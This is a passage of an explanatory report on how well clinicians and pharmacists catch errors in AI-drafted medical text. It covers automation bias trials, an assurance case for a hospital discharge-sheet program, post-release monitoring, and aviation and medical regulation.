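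Rejecting a bad draft is also a form of review. Chen and colleagues at Stanford compared 132 drafts that clinicians used with 1,438 they discarded. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors and the discarded ones 0.69. Clinicians were good at avoiding drafts with obvious problems, such as ignoring the patient's question, including another patient's data or greeting the patient by the wrong name. Subtler errors made up a slightly larger share of the errors in the used drafts than in the discarded ones. These included failing to send the patient for urgent care, following the wrong guideline, and leaving out advice on when to seek help.

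This pattern is plausible and fits Biro's results, but the evidence for it is weak. The drafts clinicians used had only 36 errors, and the shares of the subtler kinds rose by 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points, which could reflect one or two messages each. A language model counted the errors, and it had missed many in an earlier comparison with a physician. The counts are also for the drafts before editing, so clinicians may have corrected some errors before sending the reply.

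Review also takes time, which may cancel the benefit of having a draft. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) studied this at Dartmouth with 146,000 pairs of patient messages and clinicians' replies. They used nearly all of the pairs as training data and sets of 100 to 300 messages for the test. A small language model compared each AI draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence, and counted what the clinician would have to delete from the draft or add to it.

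Three small models without any special preparation did badly on 300 patient messages that paid clinicians had answered with care. On average, about 7 percent of a draft matched the clinician's reply, and the draft covered about 26 percent of what the clinician wrote. The models rarely asked patients the kinds of questions clinicians would ask. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a medicine for acid reflux. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

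According to Dartmouth's summary, physicians may spend longer editing such drafts than writing their own replies, but the study didn't measure editing time. It also treated one clinician's reply as the target, although a second clinician would have written something different too. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that a draft becomes clearly worthwhile when the physician has to change less than 30 percent of it. His colleagues estimate that drafts save them about a quarter of their time on short messages. According to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, a New York University study found a smaller saving of about 20 seconds per reply, or 7 percent, which review and editing might offset.

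In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) timed nine eye surgeons in India as they answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some by editing a draft from GPT-4o. Writing took an average of 52 seconds per answer, and editing took 28. But the surgeons changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly, and those took an average of 50 seconds each, about as long as writing. The averages imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each of the others. Nearly all the time saved therefore came from drafts the surgeons read and left unchanged, so a hospital probably can't get both the full time saving and a thorough inspection.

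Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer was written, rated the answers based on drafts as more accurate and complete, despite the light editing. They rated 7 of these answers as harmful, compared with 14 of those written without drafts. The answers written without drafts were about a quarter as long, so part of the difference may reflect surgeons typing as little as possible in an unpaid study. A low detection rate doesn't by itself mean that patients would be safer without the drafts, because that also depends on how often staff make mistakes when they write alone.

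### Trials of automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them enough. Researchers first described it in aviation. Most randomized trials with language models have tested it on diagnosis, where a physician reads a case, sees the model's advice and gives an answer.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. Each then diagnosed six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice for three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the group with unaltered advice, a difference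 of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice.

Other trials found a benefit overall. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians a version of GPT-4 designed to compare its analysis with theirs. Physicians scored 75 percent with conventional resources such as medical databases, and 82 or 85 percent with the AI, depending on whether they or the AI answered first. The AI alone averaged 87 percent. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis.

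*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and suggests diagnoses. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. The doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it. Doctors working without it could not look anything up, so the comparison favors the AI more than a comparison with ordinary practice would. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

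Unlike most studies of automation bias, this trial also included a control in which the assistant ran in the background but doctors couldn't see it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for doctors who didn't see it. Some cases therefore lead doctors and models to the same wrong diagnosis independently, and much of the agreement with wrong advice was not automation bias. The remaining difference of 17 percentage points suggests overreliance, but it was not statistically significant.

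In one trial with real patients, researchers found no sign that physicians had copied the AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians whose patients had used a chatbot before the visit with notes by other physicians. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly either. This is stronger evidence against wholesale copying than against an occasional missed error, which would barely change the notes as a whole.

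These results are compatible because the average effect depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose good advice raises physicians' accuracy by 10 points and bad advice lowers it by 30 (invented figures). The AI then helps on average as long as less than a quarter of its advice is bad. The hospital can't simply apply this reasoning to its discharge program, because a physician with an AI adviser still makes the diagnosis, while a pharmacist given a finished sheet may only read it.

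### Why reviewers miss errors

The most common explanation is fluency. Readers tend to take clumsy writing as a sign of careless work, but a language model's sentences are equally smooth whether the dose is right or wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent text increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

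The evidence for anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees, is much stronger. The same review describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a category that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
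|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Anchoring can also affect what a reviewer considers worth changing. One surgeon in Sharma and colleagues' study normally tells patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair. The draft gave one week, and the surgeon left it unchanged because it was "not completely wrong".

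Errors also become harder to spot when they are rare and reviewers never learn which ones they missed. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer puzzles about physics, probability and logic, then discuss some of them with an AI. For some participants, the AI always argued for the wrong answer in the early conversations. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, this AI later persuaded them only 21 percent of the time, while one that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time. Without that feedback, participants did not learn to distrust the AI that had been wrong, which persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the one that had been right. The study used puzzles rather than discharge sheets, but a pharmacist who signs a wrong sheet usually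 lacks feedback too, because the patient goes home and the pharmacist may never hear about the error.

Time pressure makes human review less reliable. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that patients' messages to US clinicians increased by 157 percent during the COVID-19 pandemic and have stayed near that level. People defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. If checking one warning means opening three documents, a busy pharmacist has good reason to skip the check.

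Omissions are the hardest errors to notice, and reading the draft first makes them even harder to notice because the draft then seems complete. In Sharma and colleagues' study, surgeons made 39 deletions and only 14 additions in the drafts they edited directly. Those drafts were long, so the small number of additions may partly reflect how little was missing.

### How a better model can lower vigilance

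Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their study became less alert because most of the drafts were fine. If so, a more accurate model will make reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain. A pharmacist who reads 50 discharge sheets a day comes across one harmful error a day at a harmful-error rate of 2 percent, and one every four days at 0.5 percent.

Whether this cancels the improvement depends on how good the review was to begin with (the miss rates are invented):

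| Harmful errors per 1,000 drafts | Missed by the reviewer | Harmful errors in use |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 14 |
| 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| 20 | 10% | 2 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |

If the pharmacist already misses 70 percent of errors, vigilance can't fall much further. A model with 5 harmful errors per 1,000 drafts would then be safer without any review than the old model was with it. But a hospital with excellent review could be slightly worse off after switching to a model that makes a quarter as many errors. In both cases, the hospital has to measure the detection rate again, because the rate measured with the old model no longer applies. The new model's errors may also be of a different kind. If it no longer makes obvious mistakes, the pharmacist will catch a smaller share of its errors even when reviewing just as carefully.

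### Making review more effective

Linking each sentence to its source makes the text easier to check, which should help if people defer more when checking is hard. The pharmacist could click on "5 mg once daily" and see the prescription. Links differ from the model's own explanations, which don't reliably reduce automation bias. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. But links don't reveal omissions, and they can lead to the wrong document, as the citations of misleading letters did in the Charité experiment.

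To catch omissions, the pharmacist could use a checklist of items to look up in the record, such as allergies, medicines to stop and symptoms that require urgent help. Chen and colleagues point out that without one, busy clinicians have to devise their own framework while answering the patient. As with hazard lists, it is probably best to fill in the checklist before reading the draft. The hospital would still have to test whether this works, because people can tick boxes without checking the record.

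Planting test errors addresses both the rarity of errors and the lack of feedback. Airport security software, for example, inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and notifies the screener afterward. The hospital could alter one sheet in 50, record whether the pharmacist notices, and show the result immediately. Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest that the feedback matters. As with a model judge, the results also measure $d$. If pharmacists catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate for such errors is probably between 50 and 70 percent. At one planted error a day, collecting 100 takes a little over three months. The program must restore the correct text automatically after each test, or the test could harm a patient.

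Highlighting uncertain passages, such as those where several drafts of the same sheet differ, directs reviewers to where the model is most likely to be wrong, but they may skim everything else. Suppose, hypothetically, that a pharmacist catches 30 percent of errors without highlighting. With it, the pharmacist catches 80 percent of errors in highlighted passages but only 10 percent elsewhere. The overall detection rate rises to 52 percent if the highlights cover 60 percent of the errors, but falls to 24 percent if they cover only 20 percent. Highlighting therefore needs to be tested separately.

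Capping workload is the simplest remedy but also the most expensive. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in a simulation averaged 4.5 minutes editing each AI-drafted note. At that pace, 50 discharge sheets a day would take nearly four hours. The hospital should subtract those hours before claiming the program saves time, and should not assign pharmacists more sheets than they can inspect.

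The most demanding proposal is to have people write their own answer first and then compare it with the AI's, which should prevent anchoring. Everett and colleagues' trial compared the two orders directly and found no advantage to answering first. Physicians who answered first scored 82 percent, and those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent. The difference was not significant, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points. It also wasn't designed to measure how either group handled planted errors, where answering first should help most.

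When physicians answered first, they also pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case, and the AI anchored on them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. For the comparison to be independent, neither the physician nor the AI should see the other's answer before answering.

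How reviewers are prompted when their judgment differs from the AI's also matters. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu had 96 Chinese physicians diagnose ten cases before seeing advice from GPT-5.2. Physicians who were reminded of their responsibility whenever they and the AI disagreed were right 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 59.2 percent for a control group without reminders. The reminded physicians also changed their answers more often, so part of the gain may have come from accepting good advice. The trial measured overall accuracy, not how often physicians rejected bad advice. Liu and Wu warn that people may start to ignore such prompts over time.

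Writing every sheet twice would defeat the purpose of the hospital's program. But a pharmacist could enter the dose, frequency and allergies from the record without seeing the draft, and software could then show only where the entries and the draft differ. The pharmacist would independently redo the few items that can do the most harm, and could use the time saved to inspect the rest of the sheet.

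### Does review mainly shift blame?

Some critics see the human reviewer as someone to hold responsible when the system fails. Both the software supplier and the hospital can point out that a professional approved the output. Liu and Wu note that current arrangements often place most of the liability on the individual clinician, even when the cause lies in the technology or the organization. Most of the physicians interviewed in the AI scribe study considered it their own job to catch the tool's mistakes, although some admitted that they probably trusted it more than they should.

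Requiring a reviewer's signature might be defensible if responsibility made people more careful, and Liu and Wu's trial tested this directly. Physicians who read a statement making them fully responsible for the diagnosis were right 59.6 percent of the time, compared with 59.2 percent in the control group. Those who shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers scored 49.6 percent, although the difference could be due to chance, and their confidence matched their accuracy much less well. The trial had 24 physicians in each group and no real patients or lawsuits, so it can't rule out that real liability has some effect, but it gives no support to the idea that a signature makes a reviewer more accurate.

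Human review still stops some errors, so critics go too far if they conclude that it achieves nothing. Even in Biro and colleagues' simulation, physicians stopped about a third of the serious errors, and the Stanford clinicians left most of the worst drafts unused. A pharmacist can also notice that a patient looks confused or that the record itself must be wrong, and comparing the text with the record would reveal neither.

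The criticism is fair when the organization controls everything that determines the detection rate but the reviewer bears the consequences. The hospital decides how many sheets a pharmacist must sign in an hour, whether the record is easy to open, and whether anyone may reject a draft without falling behind. From the error and miss rates in the example above, it can predict in advance that there will be 14 harmful sheets in every 1,000, though not which pharmacists will sign them. Disciplining those pharmacists afterward will not change the number.

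## The assurance case and what regulators require

The hospital now has a hazard list, automated checks, test results and a measurement of how often its pharmacists catch errors. To decide whether the discharge program may go into use, someone has to combine these into an assurance case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence and open to examination by others, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

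### The parts of an assurance case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "Every sheet shows the prescribed dose." Evidence, such as a test result, establishes a fact. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Most cases also list assumptions and defeaters. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving it, for instance that the prescription in the record is correct. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the evidence for it. For example, if a model judge graded the tests and detected no missing warnings, one defeater is that the judge may fail to detect them. The hospital has to answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

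People sometimes mistake a test report or a certificate for an assurance case:

| Document | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | The program printed no wrong dose in 3,000 test drafts | Whether the test records resemble the hospital's patients |
| Certificate | An authorized body decided that one version met a set of rules | Whether those rules cover this hospital's use |
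| Assurance case | Why the program is safe enough for this use, and under which assumptions | Hazards that nobody thought of |

An assurance case can also be badly wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it had missed the key dangers and that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. Someone who did not write the case should therefore look for its defeaters.

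### A case for the discharge program

Suppose the hospital makes this claim: fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the sheets that patients receive contain an error that could cause serious harm. It chose the limit because sheets written by its staff had serious errors at that rate (all figures in this example are invented). Six smaller claims support the main one:

| Part | Claim | Evidence | Main defeater |
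|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded use | The program drafts sheets only for adult surgical patients with fixed daily doses | Tests of the code that turns away other records | A record may describe the patient wrongly |
| Structured output | Code writes the doses and allergies into approved sentences, and the model writes only explanations and selects warnings | Code review and unit tests | The model may mention a dose in an explanation |
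| Checked doses | No sheet has a dose or frequency that differs from the prescription | Assertions on the dose lines and the explanations | The assertion may not recognize "morning and evening" as a frequency |
| Pharmacist review | Pharmacists stop most harmful errors that pass the automated checks | Results with planted errors | Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones |
| Monitoring | The hospital will notice if errors become more common | Logs, audits and incident reports | Nobody may report the errors |
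| Stop rule | The hospital can switch the program off at once and write sheets by hand | Regular drills | Staff may be out of practice |

The bounded use, structured output and checked doses limit what the model can get wrong. Pharmacists catch some of the remaining errors. Monitoring and the stop rule limit how long a problem can last.

The hospital then checks whether the numbers support the main claim. For dose errors, it takes no credit for the pharmacists:

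| Error | Per 1,000 drafts, after automated checks | Missed by pharmacists | Per 1,000 sheets in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or frequency | 0.05 | All | 0.05 |
| Missing warning | 2 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Misleading explanation | 1 | 30% | 0.30 |
| Total | | | 1.15 |

The total is above 1, so the claim fails, even though every part of the case has evidence. The hospital therefore changes the design. Pharmacists make a table of the warnings each medicine requires, and ordinary code adds them to the sheet. Only warnings that depend on the patient's history can still be missing. If this lowers the rate of missing warnings from 2 to 0.5 per 1,000 drafts, the total falls to 0.55.

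This result is better, but it still depends on uncertain estimates. If experts found five misleading explanations in 5,000 drafts, the true rate could be as high as 2.1 per 1,000. If pharmacists also miss 40 percent of these errors instead of 30, and fail to catch half of the missing warnings, the total rises to 1.14 per 1,000 and the claim fails again. All three estimates are unlikely to be that far off at once, but the hospital can't rule it out.

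The pharmacist review is the weakest part of the assurance case. Of the estimated 0.55 errors per 1,000 sheets, a pharmacist should have caught 0.50, and pharmacists may become less vigilant as errors become rarer. The hospital could have them practice more, but it would gain more by replacing generated explanations with approved ones for its most dangerous medicines, because that part of the claim would no longer depend on anyone's attention.

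### Simple guards around an untrusted model

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that confidence in a safety-critical system that uses an AI model should come mainly from simple parts that engineers can verify, and as little as possible from the model. They use "assurance" to mean good reasons to believe that harmful failures will stay below a stated rate, such as one in a million requests. Neither testing nor studying the design can justify such a rate for a machine-learned component, but engineers can understand a small conventional program that checks the model's output and blocks it or switches to a backup.

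They conclude that engineers should treat the model as a part that will sometimes fail and build the system to tolerate its failures. Engineers have long done the same with off-the-shelf software whose development nobody had documented. A guard may contain some AI, as long as simpler guards check it and the last guards are conventional.

The advantage is that the safety argument needs only weak assumptions about the model. Code writes the dose lines on the sheets, so they would still be right even if the supplier secretly replaced the hospital's model with one that doubled every dose.

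One objection is that a guard can detect an error only if someone has defined it precisely. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that fault tolerance depends on well-defined requirements. They also discuss self-driving cars, where a guard needs AI to tell whether the road is clear. Generated text has a similar problem, since judging whether an explanation is misleading requires understanding language. At Charité, the fixed rules alone left most of the serious errors in place.

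The whole system can also fail while every guard works correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many of the worst accidents, including Chernobyl and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, at least partly to unexpected interactions between parts that each met their requirements. At the hospital, a doctor might change a prescription after the sheet has been checked against it, and the patient could leave with an outdated sheet. To find such failures, the hazard analysis has to include the ward and its routines as well as the software.

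### Statistical evidence about the model itself

The alternative is to support part of the claim with measurements of the model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes this approach with what it calls learning assurance. As Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the applicant defines the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the training and test data represent them, and measures performance on data not used in training. EASA also wants a numerical bound on how much worse the model might do on new inputs.

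The argument's main premise is that a model's behavior is regular enough to predict from a representative sample. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and equipment manufacturers, point out that a trained model's outputs are statistically consistent with its training data, even though no one wrote rules for those outputs. The argument also requires a fixed version of the model and a reliable way to grade its outputs. Zhao's six-part roadmap is a version of this approach for language models.

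Lee and colleagues take a related but weaker view, arguing that a safety case for AI has to combine deduction with statistical and comparative reasoning because nobody specified the model's behavior in advance. When there is no fixed standard of correctness, the developer may have to argue that the system is no worse than the people or program it replaces. The hospital did this when it based its limit on sheets written by staff.

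Lee and colleagues also describe problems with such evidence. The model may change without announcement, new behavior can appear only after release, and the people or systems used for comparison may never have had to prove that they were safe. Bloomfield and Rushby add that people who rely on the model's own trustworthiness often don't assess realistically how much harm it could do and how much confidence that risk requires.

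Supporters can reply that guards will miss some misleading explanations because no rule recognizes them all. The hospital therefore has to measure how often misleading explanations occur or stop generating explanations.

The two positions are closer than they appear. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum in which a safety case can take more or less credit for the model itself, and they see merit in both ends. How much credit is reasonable depends mostly on the target failure rate, since testing can support a claim of 1 in 1,000 but not 1 in a billion. This is consistent with EASA's policy, which, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, will initially exclude machine learning from components at aviation's two most critical assurance levels.

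For the discharge program, the dose claim should be based on code and the explanation claim on measurements. The assurance case should argue the two claims separately, because a new model invalidates the measurements but leaves the dose argument almost unchanged.

### Monitoring after release

The assurance case is a prediction, and the hospital has to check it against what happens in use. Incident reports are the most direct evidence, but they miss many errors. At 50 discharges a day, a harmful error in 1 of every 1,000 sheets would mean about 18 harmful sheets a year. If people reported one in ten, the hospital would get about two reports a year and would have a 16 percent chance of getting none. An empty incident log is therefore poor evidence of safety. Family doctors and community pharmacists should have an easy way to report errors, because they may notice a wrong instruction that the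 patient follows without question.

Sampled audits don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. Each week, a pharmacist who did not do the original reviews might check 25 random sheets against their records. That is 1,300 sheets a year, but if 1 sheet in 1,000 is harmful, a year of audits still has a 27 percent chance of finding no harmful sheets.

The hospital can notice changes much sooner by counting events that happen more often. Suppose the automated checks normally reject 2 percent of drafts, or about seven a week. If the hospital investigates whenever they reject 15 or more in a week, it will have a false alarm about once every three years. If the rejection rate doubles, the alarm has a 43 percent chance of going off in the first week and about 81 percent within three weeks. But the rejection rate includes only errors that the checks catch, so it may stay flat while a new kind of error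 gets through.

The hospital should decide before release what will trigger a reassessment:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A wrong dose reaches a patient | Switch the program off until someone has found the cause |
| Rejected drafts reach the weekly limit | Rerun the fixed test records and look for changes in the model, prompt or patients |
| The model, the prompt or a leaflet changes | Repeat the tests that the change could affect before using the new version |
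| Another ward wants the program | Revise the hazard list and the operational profile |
| Pharmacists catch too few planted errors | Give each pharmacist fewer sheets, or generate less of the text |

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a similar rule in aviation. If an applicant changes the hardware or software that runs a model, the earlier certification does not carry over automatically, so someone has to analyze which parts of the assurance need repeating.

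A stop rule works only if someone has the authority to use it and staff can do the work without the program. Aviation professionals surveyed by EASA (2025) worried about losing skills as AI took over tasks. Discharge staff could lose theirs too, so the hospital should have them write some sheets by hand every month.

Investigators also need good logs. EASA wants data recordings for three purposes: monitoring, continuing safety assessment and accident investigation. For each sheet, the hospital should log

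- the record and any leaflets exactly as the model received them, with the full prompt
- the versions of the model and the program, and the sampling settings
- every draft, including rejected ones, with the result of each check
- the pharmacist's changes, the time spent and the final sheet.

If the hospital kept only the final sheets, it couldn't count rejections or tell whether the model or a pharmacist had introduced an error. The logs contain medical data, so the hospital has to restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them.

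Lee and colleagues propose software that connects each claim in an assurance case to current measurements and updates the case when they change. A separate validator would check the case for the regulator, and a registry would keep the approved versions. Even without such software, the hospital can write beside each claim the measurement that would disprove it, and name someone to check that measurement every week.

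### Aviation: generative systems come later

Aviation has the most detailed plans for AI rules, but the formal proposals do not yet cover generated text. On November 10, 2025, EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The notice contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and it covers machine learning that assists people or works with them under their oversight. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA plans to extend the framework to generative systems.

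EASA also promised a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In late July, EASA's list of consultations had two numbered proposals from 2026, but they covered aerodromes and environmental standards. On September 10, Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the second AI proposal was still to come and that the agency had yet to respond to comments on the first, which closed for comment in March.

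EASA's guidance is ahead of its rules. In June 2026, the agency released the proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper (EASA, 2026) and invited comments until August 12. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit knowledge. It also adds systems that operate with little or no human involvement. According to a blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the paper also covers large language models and cautiously allows off-the-shelf ones if the use is not too critical and the applicant carefully evaluates their performance.

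The same post describes two other ideas that matter for a language model. Since nobody can trace each output to a written requirement, the applicant instead has to show that the system is working within its declared conditions. A system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could also qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never where a failure would be catastrophic. The concept paper isn't binding, so following it doesn't guarantee approval.

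In a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said the need to qualify tools used on the ground would depend on whether someone fully and independently verifies the output, as it does for conventional software tools. EASA also wrote that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and advised authorities to find out whether the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. This would be a reasonable test for the hospital's pharmacists too.

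At EASA's 2025 AI conference, Lufthansa presented a language-model troubleshooting assistant that it had studied with the agency. If a mechanic checks each suggestion against the approved manual, an error mostly wastes time. But EASA has not yet said how complete that check must be, or what rate of wrong or missing steps it would accept.

In the United States, the FAA handles AI case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early example from Collins Aerospace, a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, which the pilot can accept or reject. Collins chose this function because a failure would have little effect on safety. The FAA and Collins agreed on the evidence needed for this one use, including a description of the training data and test results. The FAA's roadmap begins with models that do not keep learning after release. The Collins example is of limited help to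 someone seeking approval for generated prose, because the network produces a number that engineers can check against a conventional calculation.

### Medicine: the intended use decides

In the United States, the main legal question is whether a program counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports health professionals' decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients doesn't qualify for this exemption. The discharge program falls between these cases, because a pharmacist reads each sheet but the patient acts on it. The Act also exempts administrative software, and suppliers of AI scribes generally present their products as documentation tools.

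The exemption depends on whether professionals are able to review the basis for a recommendation, regardless of how often they do. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, physicians were able to check every draft but missed two-thirds of the serious errors. A hospital should therefore not treat the exemption as evidence that review will work.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled software that counts as a medical device. It recommends that manufacturers describe how people will use the output, how they tested the software and how they will monitor it after release. The FDA also lets manufacturers get specified future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. This suits a planned prompt revision, but it is hard to use if the supplier can change the underlying model without notice. Neither the draft guidance nor the FDA's guidance on these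 plans sets an acceptable rate of fabrications or omissions, or a method for grading free text.

In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also uses intended purpose to decide whether software is a medical device. A program that only transcribes speech is generally not a medical device, but one that helps to diagnose or treat patients can be. NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI scribes treats products that use generative AI to summarize consultations as likely medical devices. Clinicians must check the output before it becomes part of the record. The MHRA's AI Airlock, in which the regulator and developers try out ways to test new AI devices, has included note-taking software.

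England also comes closest to requiring the kind of assurance case described above. Two clinical safety standards apply to health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organizations that use it. Both require a hazard log and a clinical safety case, which a clinician with safety training has to approve. An English hospital using the discharge program would need to write its own case rather than just file the supplier's. The standards were not written for generated text, though, so each organization has to decide which omissions count as hazards, how to measure them and how many to accept.

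### Industrial standards and NIST

Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) provide methods, but few of them set limits for generated text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on evaluating AI:

| Document | What it offers for generated text | What it leaves open |
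|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010), on functional safety | Safety levels and development methods for the conventional guards | How to assure a language model inside a safety function |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), on functional safety and AI | Ways to use AI in a safety function, to guard it with conventional functions, or to use it when designing them | Binding requirements, since it is a technical report |
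| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020), on testing AI | Test methods for systems without a clear oracle, including metamorphic testing | How to grade long generated documents |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), on managing AI | Rules for how an organization assigns responsibility and manages risk | Whether any particular output is right |
| NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) | A list of risks, including fabrication, and suggested actions such as verifying the sources that outputs cite | An acceptable error rate for any particular use |

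IEC 61508 lists AI as a technique for correcting faults, but does not recommend it for the three strictest of its four safety levels. This fits the architecture-based position, because engineers can apply the standard in full to a guard that compares two doses, even if they can't apply it to the model that wrote the text.

A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 shows that an organization manages its AI in an orderly way, but a well-managed supplier can still have software that leaves out allergies. NIST's evaluation program ARIA comes closer to what the hospital needs because it adds field tests with users to ordinary model tests. Its results apply only to the systems and situations tested, so the hospital would still have to test its own system in its own setting.

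### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to many industries and imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and have the system log events automatically. They must also ensure that the system is appropriately accurate and state its level of accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, and it specifically mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

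These duties do not apply yet. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in June that the EU Council had approved changes to the Act. The changes came into force in July and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. The Act's list includes emergency patient triage but not discharge instructions, so the discharge program would be high-risk only if it counted as a regulated product that needed an outside assessment.

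The Act's rules specific to generated content mostly concern transparency, such as marking text as artificially generated. A correctly marked sheet can still state twice the correct dose. The accuracy requirement for high-risk systems also covers generated text, but the Act doesn't define accuracy for a summary or set a limit for omissions.

Technical standards are supposed to supply such details. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, and companies that follow the finished standards will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. In December 2025, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 was still encouraging more groups to help prepare them (*Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). Even the finished standards probably won't specify how many missing warnings per 1,000 sheets are acceptable for the hospital, because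 that depends on its medicines, its patients and how well its staff did without the program.
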